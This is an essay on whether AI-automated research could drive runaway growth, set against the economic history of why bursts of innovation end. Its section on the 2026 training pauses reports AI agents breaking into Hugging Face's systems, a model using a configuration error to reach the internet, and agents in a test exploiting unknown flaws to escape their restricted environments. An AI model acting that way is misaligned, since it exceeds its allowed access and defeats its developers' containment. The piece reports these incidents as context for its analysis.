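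METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but may plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, is less cautious and thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, though an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 isn't enough to tell.

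### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A doubling of the pace wouldn't by itself mean runaway growth, because a new tool can double the pace once without raising it further. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep raising the pace without any growth in chips or staff. Anthropic's recent progress doesn't answer that question, because the company's computing power was still growing, though no faster than before.

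Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort (staff and computing power together) has also grown about threefold a year. On these assumptions, each threefold gain in efficiency has required about three times the research effort. They estimate that such a gain adds about seven points to a model's score.

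The loop sustains itself if those seven points at least triple research effort, because the next threefold gain requires that increase. Each point must therefore add about 15 per cent to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to sustain the loop, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released when gains from AI were still close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, seven points would raise research effort by a factor of 1.9, well short of three, and each round would contribute less than the one before.

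In the growth equation, research effort would not rise steeply enough with technology for the loop to run away. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop even weaker. But they also think the gain per point has been rising.

The later Slack polls suggest how close the threshold might be. The gain that staff reported doubled within a few months, from six-fold with Anthropic's Mythos 5 model to 12-fold with its newest internal one. At 15 per cent a point, a doubling takes about five points, so if the newest model scored fewer than five points above Mythos 5, these figures would put the loop above the threshold. This is a very rough test, because the staff reported only how fast they did their own tasks. Research also depends on experiments that faster programming can't speed up. If half of the process ran at its old speed, doubling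 the staff's speed from six to 12 times would speed up the whole by only 8 per cent.

Forecasts made before METR's assessment were mostly lower than its result. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra now calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That result depends mostly on the assumption of compounding, and the 9 per cent estimate is evidence against it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out, and that the evidence comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

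Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measures that would help, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. If AI were replacing researchers, companies would spend more of their research budgets on chips and less on salaries. That shift would show up in their accounts, which are harder to exaggerate than answers to a poll. OpenAI has released one figure of this sort, saying in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. It didn't say what the share had been at the start.

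### Chips and experiments

Improving AI algorithms takes computing power as well as thought, because researchers test ideas by training models with them, and most ideas fail. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its products, and the rest for experiments and other training. If the number of AI researchers rose 25-fold but the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a twenty-fifth as much computing power for experiments.

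How much this would slow them down depends on whether thought can replace experiments. A cleverer researcher may need fewer trials or get the same information from smaller ones. A study of AI companies' spending tried to measure how far they can make this substitution, but its results were inconclusive. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress at Anthropic. That counts against the idea that shortages are already holding the company back, but Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis, and the company's supply of chips was still growing.

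Large training runs may also be necessary to benefit from good algorithms. Many of the best discoveries of recent years help large models much more than small ones. In an extreme version of this that Cunningham and colleagues consider, capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of algorithms and T the computing power used for training. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Any further improvement in A achieves nothing until someone builds a bigger computer. With T fixed, even a perfect AI researcher would reach a ceiling at T². The real ceiling could be much higher, because researchers have concentrated on algorithms for large models precisely because they expected to have large computers. If chips ran short, they would presumably look for different ones.

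Some of the improvements AI makes are also inherently small. Engineers often use it to speed up the low-level code that runs on chips. If that code already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. Progress can accelerate while AI makes these gains and then slow down when they run out, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

Even with unlimited chips, researchers can't run every experiment at once, because one often depends on the result of another. A thousand AI researchers may have to wait for the same result. The economist Phil Trammell argues in a 2026 Epoch AI report that such constraints could delay a singularity even after AI has fully automated research. In the growth equation, these constraints lower the exponent λ, which measures how much progress extra research effort brings.

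Anthropic has described a future in which shortages of energy and chips stall progress. The Decoder reports that the company considers this unlikely because the curves of AI progress have not flattened so far. That is weak evidence, since an S-curve also shows hardly any flattening in its early part.

### Money

The four largest spenders, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count in Tom's Hardware. That was 77 per cent more than the year before. In July, Fortune reported that Amazon alone intended to spend $220 billion. If the combined spending kept growing by 77 per cent a year, it would exceed the present output of the whole world within nine years. Growth in AI investment must therefore slow before long unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

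The loop through the whole economy, in which better AI raises output and output pays for more chips, is weak so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten said that AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

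A smaller loop does seem to work inside the AI companies. Better models attract customers, whose payments help buy chips. But outside investors still finance most of these companies' spending, so that spending depends on how much investors expect AI to earn. Anthropic's stock-market listing, planned for late November 2026, could be the largest ever.

If investors lost confidence, progress would slow but probably not stop. Companies would keep running their existing chips and would still have the algorithms. But they could no longer buy several times as many chips every year, so their research labour would grow far more slowly than 25-fold. The loop would stop for lack of money only if AI revenue were then too small to fund further growth, or if AI's owners spent it on other things.

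### Power connections and public consent

A data centre needs land, a connection to the electricity grid and permission to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before they ran into limits on power and other inputs. This estimate considers physical limits and assumes that people will allow the power stations and cables to be built.

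In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The cancelled projects were worth $85 billion over three years, less than an eighth of what the four largest spenders planned to invest in 2026 alone. A developer that one county turns away can usually try another, with a delay of some months. Opposition would have a much larger effect if it became national policy.

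No national government had adopted such a policy in response to AI companies' own warnings in September 2026. That month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down and for governments to regulate it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves.

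### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 for security reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then suspended part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

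OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then set teams of AI agents to try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and used them to get out and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It also barred the models from the internet during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

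Eleven days is about 3 per cent of a year, so a pause that short can only delay a singularity, and by less time than many ordinary technical setbacks. The new restrictions may cause a longer delay than the pause did if they slow every later experiment. The pauses do show that a company can stop its most valuable work within days when it sees a reason to. A far worse incident could lead to a longer stop, perhaps one the company hadn't chosen.

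If one company stops alone, its rivals can continue. Anthropic has therefore called for a global mechanism that would let countries slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI and verify that others were doing the same. A lasting agreement of that kind is the closest thing to a way of stopping the loop, because it would cover all the major developers and the chips they need. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is much harder to hide than the blueprints that smugglers took out of England, but anyone who obtains a copy of a finished AI model can run it elsewhere.

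Even then, governments would have to keep lowering the limit. Suppose they capped the computing power for any training run. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, developers could do 81 times as much under the cap after four years. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which algorithms for small models improve only 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the gain would be about fivefold. How often governments had to renegotiate the cap would depend on which estimate is closer, and researchers can't establish that from the data companies have published.

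## What a society must provide for innovation to continue

A government that capped AI training would be deciding how far a new technology may go, as guilds, kings, parliaments and rioting crowds have done before. Those earlier decisions help explain why so many bursts of invention ended. Economic historians ask what a society must provide for invention to continue for centuries.

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying the prerequisites of lasting growth, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025). Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a mathematical theory of creative destruction, the process in which new products and firms displace old ones.

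### Knowing how and knowing why

Mokyr (2005) estimates in *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology* that economies grew by about 0.15 to 0.2 per cent a year before the Industrial Revolution. At that rate, output takes 350 to 460 years to double, compared with 47 years at the later rate of 1.5 per cent.

People still invented things in the slow centuries. Medieval Europeans invented the mechanical clock and spectacles, and adopted paper and Arabic numerals from elsewhere. Some places also had spurts of growth that later faded. *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2025) gives Renaissance Italy, seventeenth-century Sweden and the Dutch Golden Age as examples. Mokyr attributes most growth before 1750 to trade, peace and law. In *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development*, Mokyr (2005) explains that this kind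 of growth is limited, because little remains to gain once merchants have found the best uses for existing techniques. A war or a bad government can also undo it.

Mokyr explains the lack of technological growth by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Prescriptive knowledge is a set of instructions for making something, like a recipe. Propositional knowledge describes regularities in nature. The part of it that supports a technique is called the technique's epistemic base. For centuries brewers knew that foam from one batch would start the next, but they didn't know that the foam contained living yeast, so when a batch went wrong, they could only guess at the cause.

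A wider epistemic base helps an inventor rule out hopeless projects, such as the alchemy on which Isaac Newton spent years, and see which features of a working technique are worth changing. The base doesn't have to be true to be useful. Engineers drained swamps because they believed that bad air caused malaria, and the draining did reduce the disease.

The steam engine shows how the two kinds of knowledge can advance each other. In the 1640s and 1650s, experimenters in Italy and Germany found that air has weight and presses hard on any vessel with a vacuum inside. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 used that pressure. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the atmosphere pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. In the 1760s James Watt worked out that most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder after each jet, so he condensed it in a separate vessel and kept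 the cylinder hot. Watt's success led scientists to ask how much work a given amount of heat could do. Sadi Carnot's answer in 1824 became a foundation of thermodynamics, which later engineers used to calculate how much more an engine could be improved.

Earlier inventions rarely set off such a sequence. Mokyr calls a radical novelty, such as the windmill or the printing press, a macroinvention, and a small improvement to an existing technique a microinvention. A miller who doesn't know why one sail works better than another can still improve his mill by trial and error, but he soon runs out of changes that help. Mokyr compares an unchanging epistemic base to a fixed factor of production, like a field that yields less extra grain with each added worker. In the growth equation, an unchanging base would make φ low or negative, and new science could raise it again.

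Knowing why something works also helps persuade other people. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) describes Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian physician who found in the 1840s that far fewer mothers died in childbirth when doctors washed their hands. He couldn't explain why, and his colleagues were slow to adopt the practice. If he could have shown them the bacteria, he might have convinced them sooner.

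### People who can build it, and knowledge they can reach

Mokyr's second requirement is competence, the skill to carry out someone else's instructions. Instructions are never complete, so the person following them has to fill the gaps from experience. Mokyr compares inventing a technique to composing a piano sonata, and carrying it out to playing the sonata. Leonardo da Vinci drew a helicopter, but nobody could build it. Britain around 1750 had many mechanics who could turn a drawing into a working machine, and Mokyr considers this one of its main advantages over the rest of Europe.

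Knowledge is also of little use to people who can't find it. Mokyr argues that the access cost of knowledge, the time and money needed to look something up, fell steeply in the eighteenth century as publishers brought out technical encyclopedias, manuals and journals. Patents also made knowledge easier to find. In 1778 the judge Lord Mansfield ruled that a British patent must describe the invention fully enough for a trained person to understand it, so inventors had to disclose how their devices worked in return for a temporary monopoly.

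Some historians doubt that science mattered much to the Industrial Revolution. The Academy names the economic historian Robert Allen as a recent example. Few of the early inventions came directly from scientists' discoveries, and a clever carpenter could build a spinning jenny without knowing any physics. As late as 1870, a panel of British civil engineers reported that English engineers learned their work by apprenticeship and that theory was not customarily considered essential. This is good evidence that a society can begin to industrialise with little science, but weaker evidence about why growth continued, the question Mokyr set out to answer. Nobody could have developed electrical generators, synthetic fertiliser or computer chips by tinkering alone, and without them the growth of the early nineteenth century might have levelled off as earlier spurts had.

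Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) says the winners fully deserved the prize but objects to the Nobel committee's claim that they had "explained" innovation-driven growth, because nobody has yet explained it completely.

### How creative destruction pays for innovation

Mokyr worked from historical records, and Aghion and Howitt from the behaviour of modern firms. More than a tenth of American companies close every year and about as many open, yet growth in rich countries looks smooth. Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model shows how this turnover can produce steady growth.

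A firm that invents a better product gets a patent and can charge more than the product costs to make. That profit is its reward, but the patent protects it only against copies. It doesn't stop a rival from inventing something better still, and when one does, the profit passes to the rival. The value of an innovation to its owner is therefore

V = π / (r + x),

where π (pi) is the yearly profit, r is the interest rate and x is the chance per year that a rival takes over. If the profit is $10 million, the interest rate 5 per cent and the yearly chance of displacement 15 per cent, the patent is worth $50 million.

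Firms keep adding research as long as the value of an innovation, V, exceeds the average cost of producing one. More research raises x, the yearly rate at which new leaders emerge, and this lowers V until it equals the average cost. If an innovation costs $50 million, x settles at 15 per cent, so a new leader emerges about every seven years. If each innovation improves productivity by 10 per cent, the economy grows by about 1.4 per cent a year.

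The leading firm has a strong incentive to interfere with this process. Suppose it persuades the government to demand a licence that doubles the cost of bringing a new product to market, to $100 million. Research then falls until x is only 5 per cent. The leader can expect to stay on top for 20 years instead of seven, and its patent is now worth $100 million. The firm would be willing to spend up to $50 million lobbying for the licence. Economic growth drops to about 0.5 per cent a year, but that loss is spread across millions of customers, few of whom will notice it.

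Even without such interference, the market may do too little research or too much. It does too little because later inventors keep building on an innovation after its owner has stopped profiting from it. It does too much when a firm takes a rival's whole profit with a product that is only slightly better, which economists call business stealing. Which effect is larger varies between industries, so the model doesn't give a general case for subsidies.

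Later work on the model suggests that innovation suffers when an industry has too little competition or too much. The Nobel Prize essay mentions the dominance of a few large firms as one explanation for slower growth in recent decades. Bloom and colleagues offer a competing explanation, that ideas are getting harder to find, though both could be partly right.

Under the model, a singularity would also be disruptive. If each innovation still raised productivity by 10 per cent, growth of 30 per cent a year would require a new leader about every four months. A patent that earned $10 million a year would then be worth less than $4 million, too little to pay for most research. Very fast growth would need much larger gains from each innovation, much cheaper research, or leaders who keep replacing their own products, as AI companies now do.

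### Why losers turn to politics

People who lose from an invention can't do much about it in the market. A weaver who dislikes power looms can refuse to buy machine-made cloth, but he can't stop his neighbours from buying it. To try to stop the looms, he has to appeal to a guild, a court or a parliament, or join a riot.

Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, puts this into a formula. With slightly simplified symbols, the decision on a new technique is

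G = aM + bD + (1 − a − b)V.

M is the market's verdict, D is the verdict of an authority such as a parliament, a court or even a mob, and V is the result of a popular vote. Each is 1 for accepting the technique and 0 for refusing it. The weights can stand for the share of cases that the market, the authority and the voters each decide. Much of the struggle over technology is about who gets to decide, because changing the weights changes how many inventions go ahead. Suppose the market would accept every useful invention, while the authority and the voters would refuse them all. If a, the market's weight, is 0.9, nine-tenths of the inventions go ahead, but if the losers cut a to 0.3, only three-tenths do.

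Owners of machinery have fought new techniques less often than one might expect. When steam threatened the water mills of Lancashire, the mill owners bought steam engines. A craftsman who has spent twenty years learning a trade can't replace his skill so easily, especially late in life. So skilled workers have been among the most determined opponents of new techniques, and they had guilds to organise them. Some historians defend the guilds because they trained apprentices and passed on techniques. Mokyr accepts this but argues that many guilds later turned against new methods.

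In 1561, a coppersmith in Nuremberg invented a better lathe. Under pressure from the metal turners' guild, the city council made him promise not to sell it outside his own craft and then threatened to imprison anyone who did (Mokyr, 1992, *Technological Inertia in Economic History*). Campaigns to block a new technology tend to succeed when a few people stand to lose a great deal and the gains are spread thinly over many. But British handloom weavers, who had as much to lose as anyone, failed to slow the power loom, while farm labourers slowed the spread of threshing machines by rioting.

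The government's attitude often decided whether resistance to new machines succeeded. A law of 1551 had banned gig mills, machines for finishing woollen cloth, and the authorities still enforced it in the late eighteenth century. Wool workers asked Parliament to keep the restrictions and to suppress newer machines. Parliament refused, repealed the ban in 1809 and sent soldiers against the Luddites, who were breaking machines. In the West of England, where local magistrates sided with the protesters, the wool industry declined and Yorkshire took its place. Opponents of machinery seem to have been more successful in France, and Mokyr suggests that this may be one reason Britain industrialised first.

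Compensating the people who lose from innovation is a gentler way to reduce resistance, and the winners gain enough in principle to pay for it. They rarely pay directly, because it is hard to work out who lost and how much. Unemployment benefits and retraining make up for part of the loss. The Nobel essay recommends protecting workers instead of their jobs.

Resistance can also prevent harm. Mokyr points out that most new ideas are bad, and that asbestos and leaded petrol probably did more harm than good. Trying every new idea would waste enormous resources, but a society that refused to try anything uncertain would still be in the Stone Age. Nobody can reliably tell a useful invention from a harmful one before trying it, so a cap on AI training could turn out to be a sensible precaution or a mistake like the gig-mill law.

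### Cardwell's law

The British historian Donald Cardwell observed that "no nation has been very creative for more than an historically short period" (quoted in Econlib's *Cardwell’s Cage and How to Break Free*). Econlib adds that the same seems true of individual cities. Joel Mokyr named this pattern Cardwell's law, and his own version applies to a society "left on its own" (quoted in SKMurphy's *Joel Mokyr on Creative Forces and Cardwell’s Law*, 2012).

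Mokyr (1994), in *Cardwell's Law and the political economy of technological progress*, gives a political explanation for the pattern. In his later summary, progress in any one society is temporary because many powerful enemies, who have a stake in existing techniques or dislike change of any kind, continually threaten it. Inventors have to keep winning, and a single defeat may be enough to stop them if their opponents use it to change the rules. The weights in his 1997 formula show how this can happen. For example, a guild that gains the right to license all new machines doesn't have to fight each one separately.

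A small yearly risk is enough to produce the law. If the opponents have a 1 per cent chance each year of capturing the authorities, and keep control once they have it, the society has a 37 per cent chance of staying open to innovation for one century and a 13 per cent chance for two.

Innovators can also come to oppose later innovations. In the 1460s, the guilds of scribes fought the printing press and soon lost. The printers then formed their own guilds, which kept printing technology from changing until the Industrial Revolution. As late as 1772, the master printers of Basel used the law to stop Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts.

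Britain's later history fits the law fairly well. Within two generations of its mid-Victorian peak, it had gone from technological leader to follower. Mokyr blames this partly on trade unions that obstructed new methods and on schools that taught contempt for industry, but he admits that calling resistance the main cause would be an exaggeration. Other countries might have caught up whatever the British did.

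The law is hard to test because "historically short" could mean fifty years or three hundred. It also concerns which countries are unusually creative rather than whether growth continues. Britain lost its lead, but British incomes kept rising because people there could adopt American and German inventions. A country can therefore keep growing after its creativity fades, as long as another country is still inventing.

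### Many competing states

In Reason's *Creative Forces* (1993), Mokyr argued that Europe escaped stagnation because it consisted of many rival states. A ruler who suppressed a new idea risked seeing a neighbour adopt it, and an inventor treated badly in one state could move to another. Mokyr traces the idea to the philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume wrote in 1742 that small neighbouring states favour learning because no single authority can impose its opinions on all of them. Kant wrote in 1784 that no state could let its internal culture slacken without losing power to the rest.

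Honoré Blanc pioneered interchangeable parts for French muskets in the 1780s, against fierce resistance from the armourers. Fifty years later, a Frenchman who had invented a sewing machine met similar opposition. Both technologies flourished in the United States, where interchangeable parts became known as the American System. Britain also gained from foreign inventors such as Guglielmo Marconi, who brought his work on radio from Italy.

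Simple arithmetic shows how much the number of states could matter. Suppose each state is open to innovation only a fifth of the time, independently of the others.

| Number of independent states | Share of the time in which at least one is open |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

With twenty states, innovation would almost always be under way in at least one, even though Cardwell's law held in every one. This depends on the states being independent of one another. If one empire conquers all twenty, or if all accept the same religious ban, the figure falls back to 20 per cent. People and ideas must also be able to cross the borders. Mokyr stresses that European thinkers wrote for an international public, so a book that one prince banned could find a printer and readers elsewhere.

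A worldwide agreement to slow AI, like the one Anthropic has called for, would deliberately remove the option of appealing to a rival state if the agreement turned out to be a mistake.

### Objections to this account of Europe's rise

The biggest difficulty is that fragmentation can't by itself explain why growth took off when it did, because Europe had been fragmented for more than a thousand years before it industrialised. Mokyr uses the same reasoning against explanations based on Europe's climate or coal, which had not changed either. He argues that what changed was the Industrial Enlightenment, his name for a movement in the eighteenth century when educated people came to believe that they should study nature to improve production. Fragmentation would then have protected the movement without causing it. But a condition that never changes can still be necessary, and coal might have played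 a similar part to fragmentation, since it could power no machinery until someone had built a steam engine.

Fragmentation has also failed to produce growth elsewhere. India was divided among rival states for long periods and had no industrial revolution of its own. Mokyr can reply that competition works only if ideas and people move freely, but this makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders can then say that any fragmented region that stagnated wasn't connected enough.

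Rival states also fight one another, and Mokyr concedes that the costs of Europe's wars may have exceeded the gains from competition. Europe also may not have been far ahead when industrialisation began. The California school of historians argues that China was about as rich until 1750 or later, and that many of Europe's supposed advantages existed there too. Newer estimates, cited by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, date the divergence to about 1700. They narrow the disagreement over timing but don't settle why the two regions diverged.

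Finally, Europe is a single case. Historians can list dozens of ways it differed from other places in 1750, some of which may have held it back. Mokyr accepts that chance played a large part and that wars, greedy tax collectors or religious authorities could have prevented growth.

### Secure property and limits on rulers

Other economists put the protection of property first. Douglass North, who won the economics prize in 1993, argued that people invest only if they expect to keep the proceeds, and that a ruler strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to take it. A ruler's promise to respect property is therefore worth little unless someone can enforce it. In a 1989 paper, North and Barry Weingast found such a check in England's revolution of 1688, after which the Crown could no longer raise taxes or change the terms of its loans without Parliament. Investors came to trust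 the government, which could then borrow much more at lower interest.

Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, call institutions inclusive if they let most people own property, enter trades and share political power, and extractive if they serve a small elite. Their theory adds a motive for resisting innovation that Aghion and Howitt's model leaves out. A ruler may block a new industry that would make him richer because it would also enrich people who could overthrow him.

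In 2001 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson used data from 64 former European colonies to test whether institutions affect national income. Where disease killed many settlers, few Europeans stayed, and the colonisers set up institutions to extract wealth. Where settlers survived, they demanded the property rights and checks on government they knew from home. Colonies that had high settler death rates are poorer today, and the economists argued that those death rates could affect present incomes only through institutions.

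Critics have disputed both the data and the reasoning. David Albouy found that the study had assigned 36 of its 64 countries death rates from other countries it treated as similar. Edward Glaeser and colleagues pointed out that settlers brought their education as well as their laws, so schooling might explain the result. Gregory Clark found no sign in English land values and rents that property had become more secure after 1688. It seems to have been fairly secure already, long before growth accelerated.

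Mokyr agrees that few people would have invested in new machines without secure property, but he doesn't think secure property is enough. Some sophisticated commercial societies invented very little because they had only a limited understanding of why their techniques worked. Qing China also had effective property rights and internal peace.

Property rights can also conflict with creative destruction. Innovation requires property to be safe from theft and confiscation, but not from competition. A guild's monopoly and a weaver's skill are both valuable property, and if the law protected the value of everything people own, no one could introduce a better product.

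The evidence on patents is similarly mixed. Americans in the early nineteenth century had a cheap and open patent system, yet Britain, whose system was expensive and protected inventors poorly, led the world in invention. The Netherlands and Switzerland had no patents in the later nineteenth century and don't seem to have fallen behind, though as small countries they could copy what others had invented. Rich countries may also have strong patents partly because they are rich and have more inventions to protect.

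### Starting, sustaining and varying conditions

The table sorts the conditions by what the historical evidence suggests about them.

| Role | Condition | Main reason for placing it there |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to start | Skilled people who can build new devices | Designs without builders stayed on paper |
| Needed to start | Reasonable safety from robbery and confiscation | Few people invest in a machine that they expect to lose |
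| Needed to start | Some room to try new methods | Invention continued where bans were weak or local |
| Needed to sustain | Growing knowledge of why techniques work | Improvement by trial and error runs out |
| Needed to sustain | Cheap access to that knowledge | Inventors can't build on what they can't find |
| Needed to sustain | Authorities that regularly refuse to protect incumbents | One lasting victory for the opponents can end progress |
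| Needed to sustain | Somewhere else to go when a society closes | Single societies seem to lose their creativity |
| Differs between successful societies | Strength of patents | Britain, the United States and Switzerland had very different systems |
| Differs between successful societies | Role of the state in research and industry | France paid inventors pensions, whereas Britain mostly left rewards to the market |
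| Differs between successful societies | Extent of democracy | Few Britons could vote in 1800, and imperial Germany led in chemistry |

The boundaries are rough, since conditions in the first group remain necessary later. Mokyr warned in 1992 that economic history contains no strictly necessary or sufficient conditions. Democracy is especially hard to place. A broad electorate can stop a small elite from blocking innovation, but it can also vote to protect existing jobs. Mokyr thinks democracies make inefficient decisions about technology, but that twentieth-century dictatorships generally made worse ones.

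AI could help most with the second group's need for knowledge. The Nobel Prize essay suggests that it could strengthen the feedback between knowing why something works and knowing how to make it work. The essay lists mostly political threats to growth: dominant firms, restrictions on academic freedom, knowledge that stops crossing borders, and groups that block change because they expect to lose from it. Faster invention would probably increase this resistance to change, because more people would see their skills lose value during their careers.

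## How war, disorder and excessive stability affect innovation

People use the word "stability" for three conditions that affect innovation differently. Inventors need protection from robbers, for example, but do better when established firms are not protected from competition by inventors. The first condition is physical safety, which means that people, buildings and power lines survive from one year to the next. The second is predictable rules, which let people know in advance what they may do, what they may keep and who will settle a dispute. The third is an unchanging distribution of power, in which the same families, firms, parties or guilds remain dominant.

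War, disorder and excessive stability can each occur without the others. Germany was at peace in the spring of 1933, but a single law ended the careers of the Jewish professors at its universities. Italy changed governments constantly after the Second World War, yet *Political Instability and Economic Growth* (Alesina, Ozler and colleagues, 1992) notes that minor reshuffles of its coalitions caused little uncertainty. Similar reshuffles in Turkey in the late 1970s were signs of deeper unrest and ended in a military coup. A guild town could have peace and strict laws but hardly any invention.

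### Shorter horizons and smaller budgets

Disorder can harm innovation long before it damages any laboratories, because research takes a long time to pay off. Suppose a project will be worth $100 million when it succeeds, the interest rate is 5 per cent, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that a coup, a riot or a new decree wipes out the owner's claim. The table gives the project's value today, in millions of dollars.

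| Years until the project pays | Without the political risk | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 86 |
| 5 | 78 | 46 |
| 10 | 61 | 21 |
| 20 | 38 | 5 |

The one-year project loses a tenth of its value, and the twenty-year project loses almost nine-tenths. An investor in such a country would do better with a short project, such as importing phones, than with a long one, such as developing a drug.

In Aghion and Howitt's model, a yearly risk h of losing everything to politics lowers the value of an innovation from π/(r + x) to π/(r + x + h). With the earlier figures of $10 million in yearly profit (π), 5 per cent interest (r) and a 15 per cent chance of displacement by a rival (x), a 10 per cent political risk cuts the value from $50 million to $33 million. If an innovation still costs $50 million, firms cut research until the chance of displacement falls to 5 per cent, and growth drops from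 about 1.4 to 0.5 per cent a year, the same effect as a licence that doubled the cost of every new product.

Zablotsky (1996), in *Political Stability and Economic Growth. A Two Way Relation*, points out that entrepreneurs may also put off irreversible investments until the uncertainty is over, or send their capital abroad. Waiting can make sense even when a project would be profitable on average. Suppose a laboratory costs $100 million, and will be worth $180 million if the government wins next year's election and $60 million if it loses, with even odds. Building now brings an expected profit of $20 million. Waiting for the result, and building only if the government wins, brings an expected profit of $40 million, worth about $38 million today. If there is a new crisis every year, investors may keep waiting.

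Political instability can also shorten a government's planning horizon. Alesina and colleagues cite models in which a government that expects to fall deliberately leaves worse conditions to its successor, and they suggest that a weak government has to be more attentive to lobbyists. A government that expects to fall has an obvious reason to cut research, since the results will arrive after it has left office.

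### Falling governments and slower growth

Alesina, Özler and colleagues (1996) tested whether political instability slowed growth in 113 countries between 1950 and 1982. They defined instability as how likely a government was to fall, whether by constitutional means or by force. They couldn't observe this likelihood directly, so they estimated it from events such as cabinet changes and earlier falls of governments.

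The simplest comparison in the 1992 version covers average growth in 98 countries from 1960 to 1985. A country whose yearly chance of a change of government was ten percentage points higher grew about 1.1 percentage points a year more slowly, after allowing for differences in initial income, schooling and other factors. Over 25 years, that would leave income, and any research budget set as a fixed share of it, about a quarter lower. When Alesina and colleagues counted only coups and changes that brought a different party or coalition to power, the difference in growth was 2.6 points a year.

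But slow growth can also bring governments down, so this comparison may partly confuse cause and effect. The study therefore estimated both effects at once, which requires variables that directly affect only one of the two outcomes. It used primary schooling to predict growth, and past cabinet reshuffles and changes of government to predict new changes of government. Instability still reduced growth. Raising the chance of a change of government from the average of 28 per cent to about 66 per cent lowered growth by 1.4 percentage points, roughly a third of what the simple comparison implies. Slow growth didn't make a change of government more likely in the same year, although it did seem to make coups more likely.

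The method assumes that last year's change of government affects this year's growth only by making another change more likely. I doubt this is quite right, because investors may still be waiting to see what last year's new government will do. The estimate is also less certain in the sample that starts in 1960 and includes most of the African countries. John Londregan and Keith Poole had earlier used the same statistical technique to study coups and found no reduction in growth.

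Counting changes of government is a crude way to measure disorder. Industrial countries changed governments in 39 per cent of years and African countries in only 21 per cent, though the African figure probably misses some changes. The count ignores how governments change, which differs between the two groups. A scheduled election may replace everyone in power but leave contracts, courts and universities as they were.

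The study also measures output, which many of these countries increased mainly by adopting technology from abroad. Studies of scientists and inventors come closer to measuring what a singularity depends on.

### A scientific community cut in two

In 1914 war split the world's scientists into two camps within weeks. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used the split to study what scientists lose when they can't follow one another's latest work. Foreign journals arrived very late, and conferences closed or admitted only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its former allies to punish them for their part in it. Both camps lost access to a lot of first-rate work. Before the war, Germans had won more than 40 per cent of the Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry, the British 20 per cent and the French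 15 per cent.

The data come from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. The share of references to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent, relative to references to work from home. Scientists probably hadn't seen the newer work, because their citations of the enemy's pre-war papers held up. If they had read the newer work and refused to cite it out of patriotism, they should have stopped citing the pre-war papers too.

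Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by comparing fields that had depended on the other camp's best research, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had depended on research from home, such as American biology. After 1914 the American biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Output fell about twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent, and it fell most for the most productive scientists.

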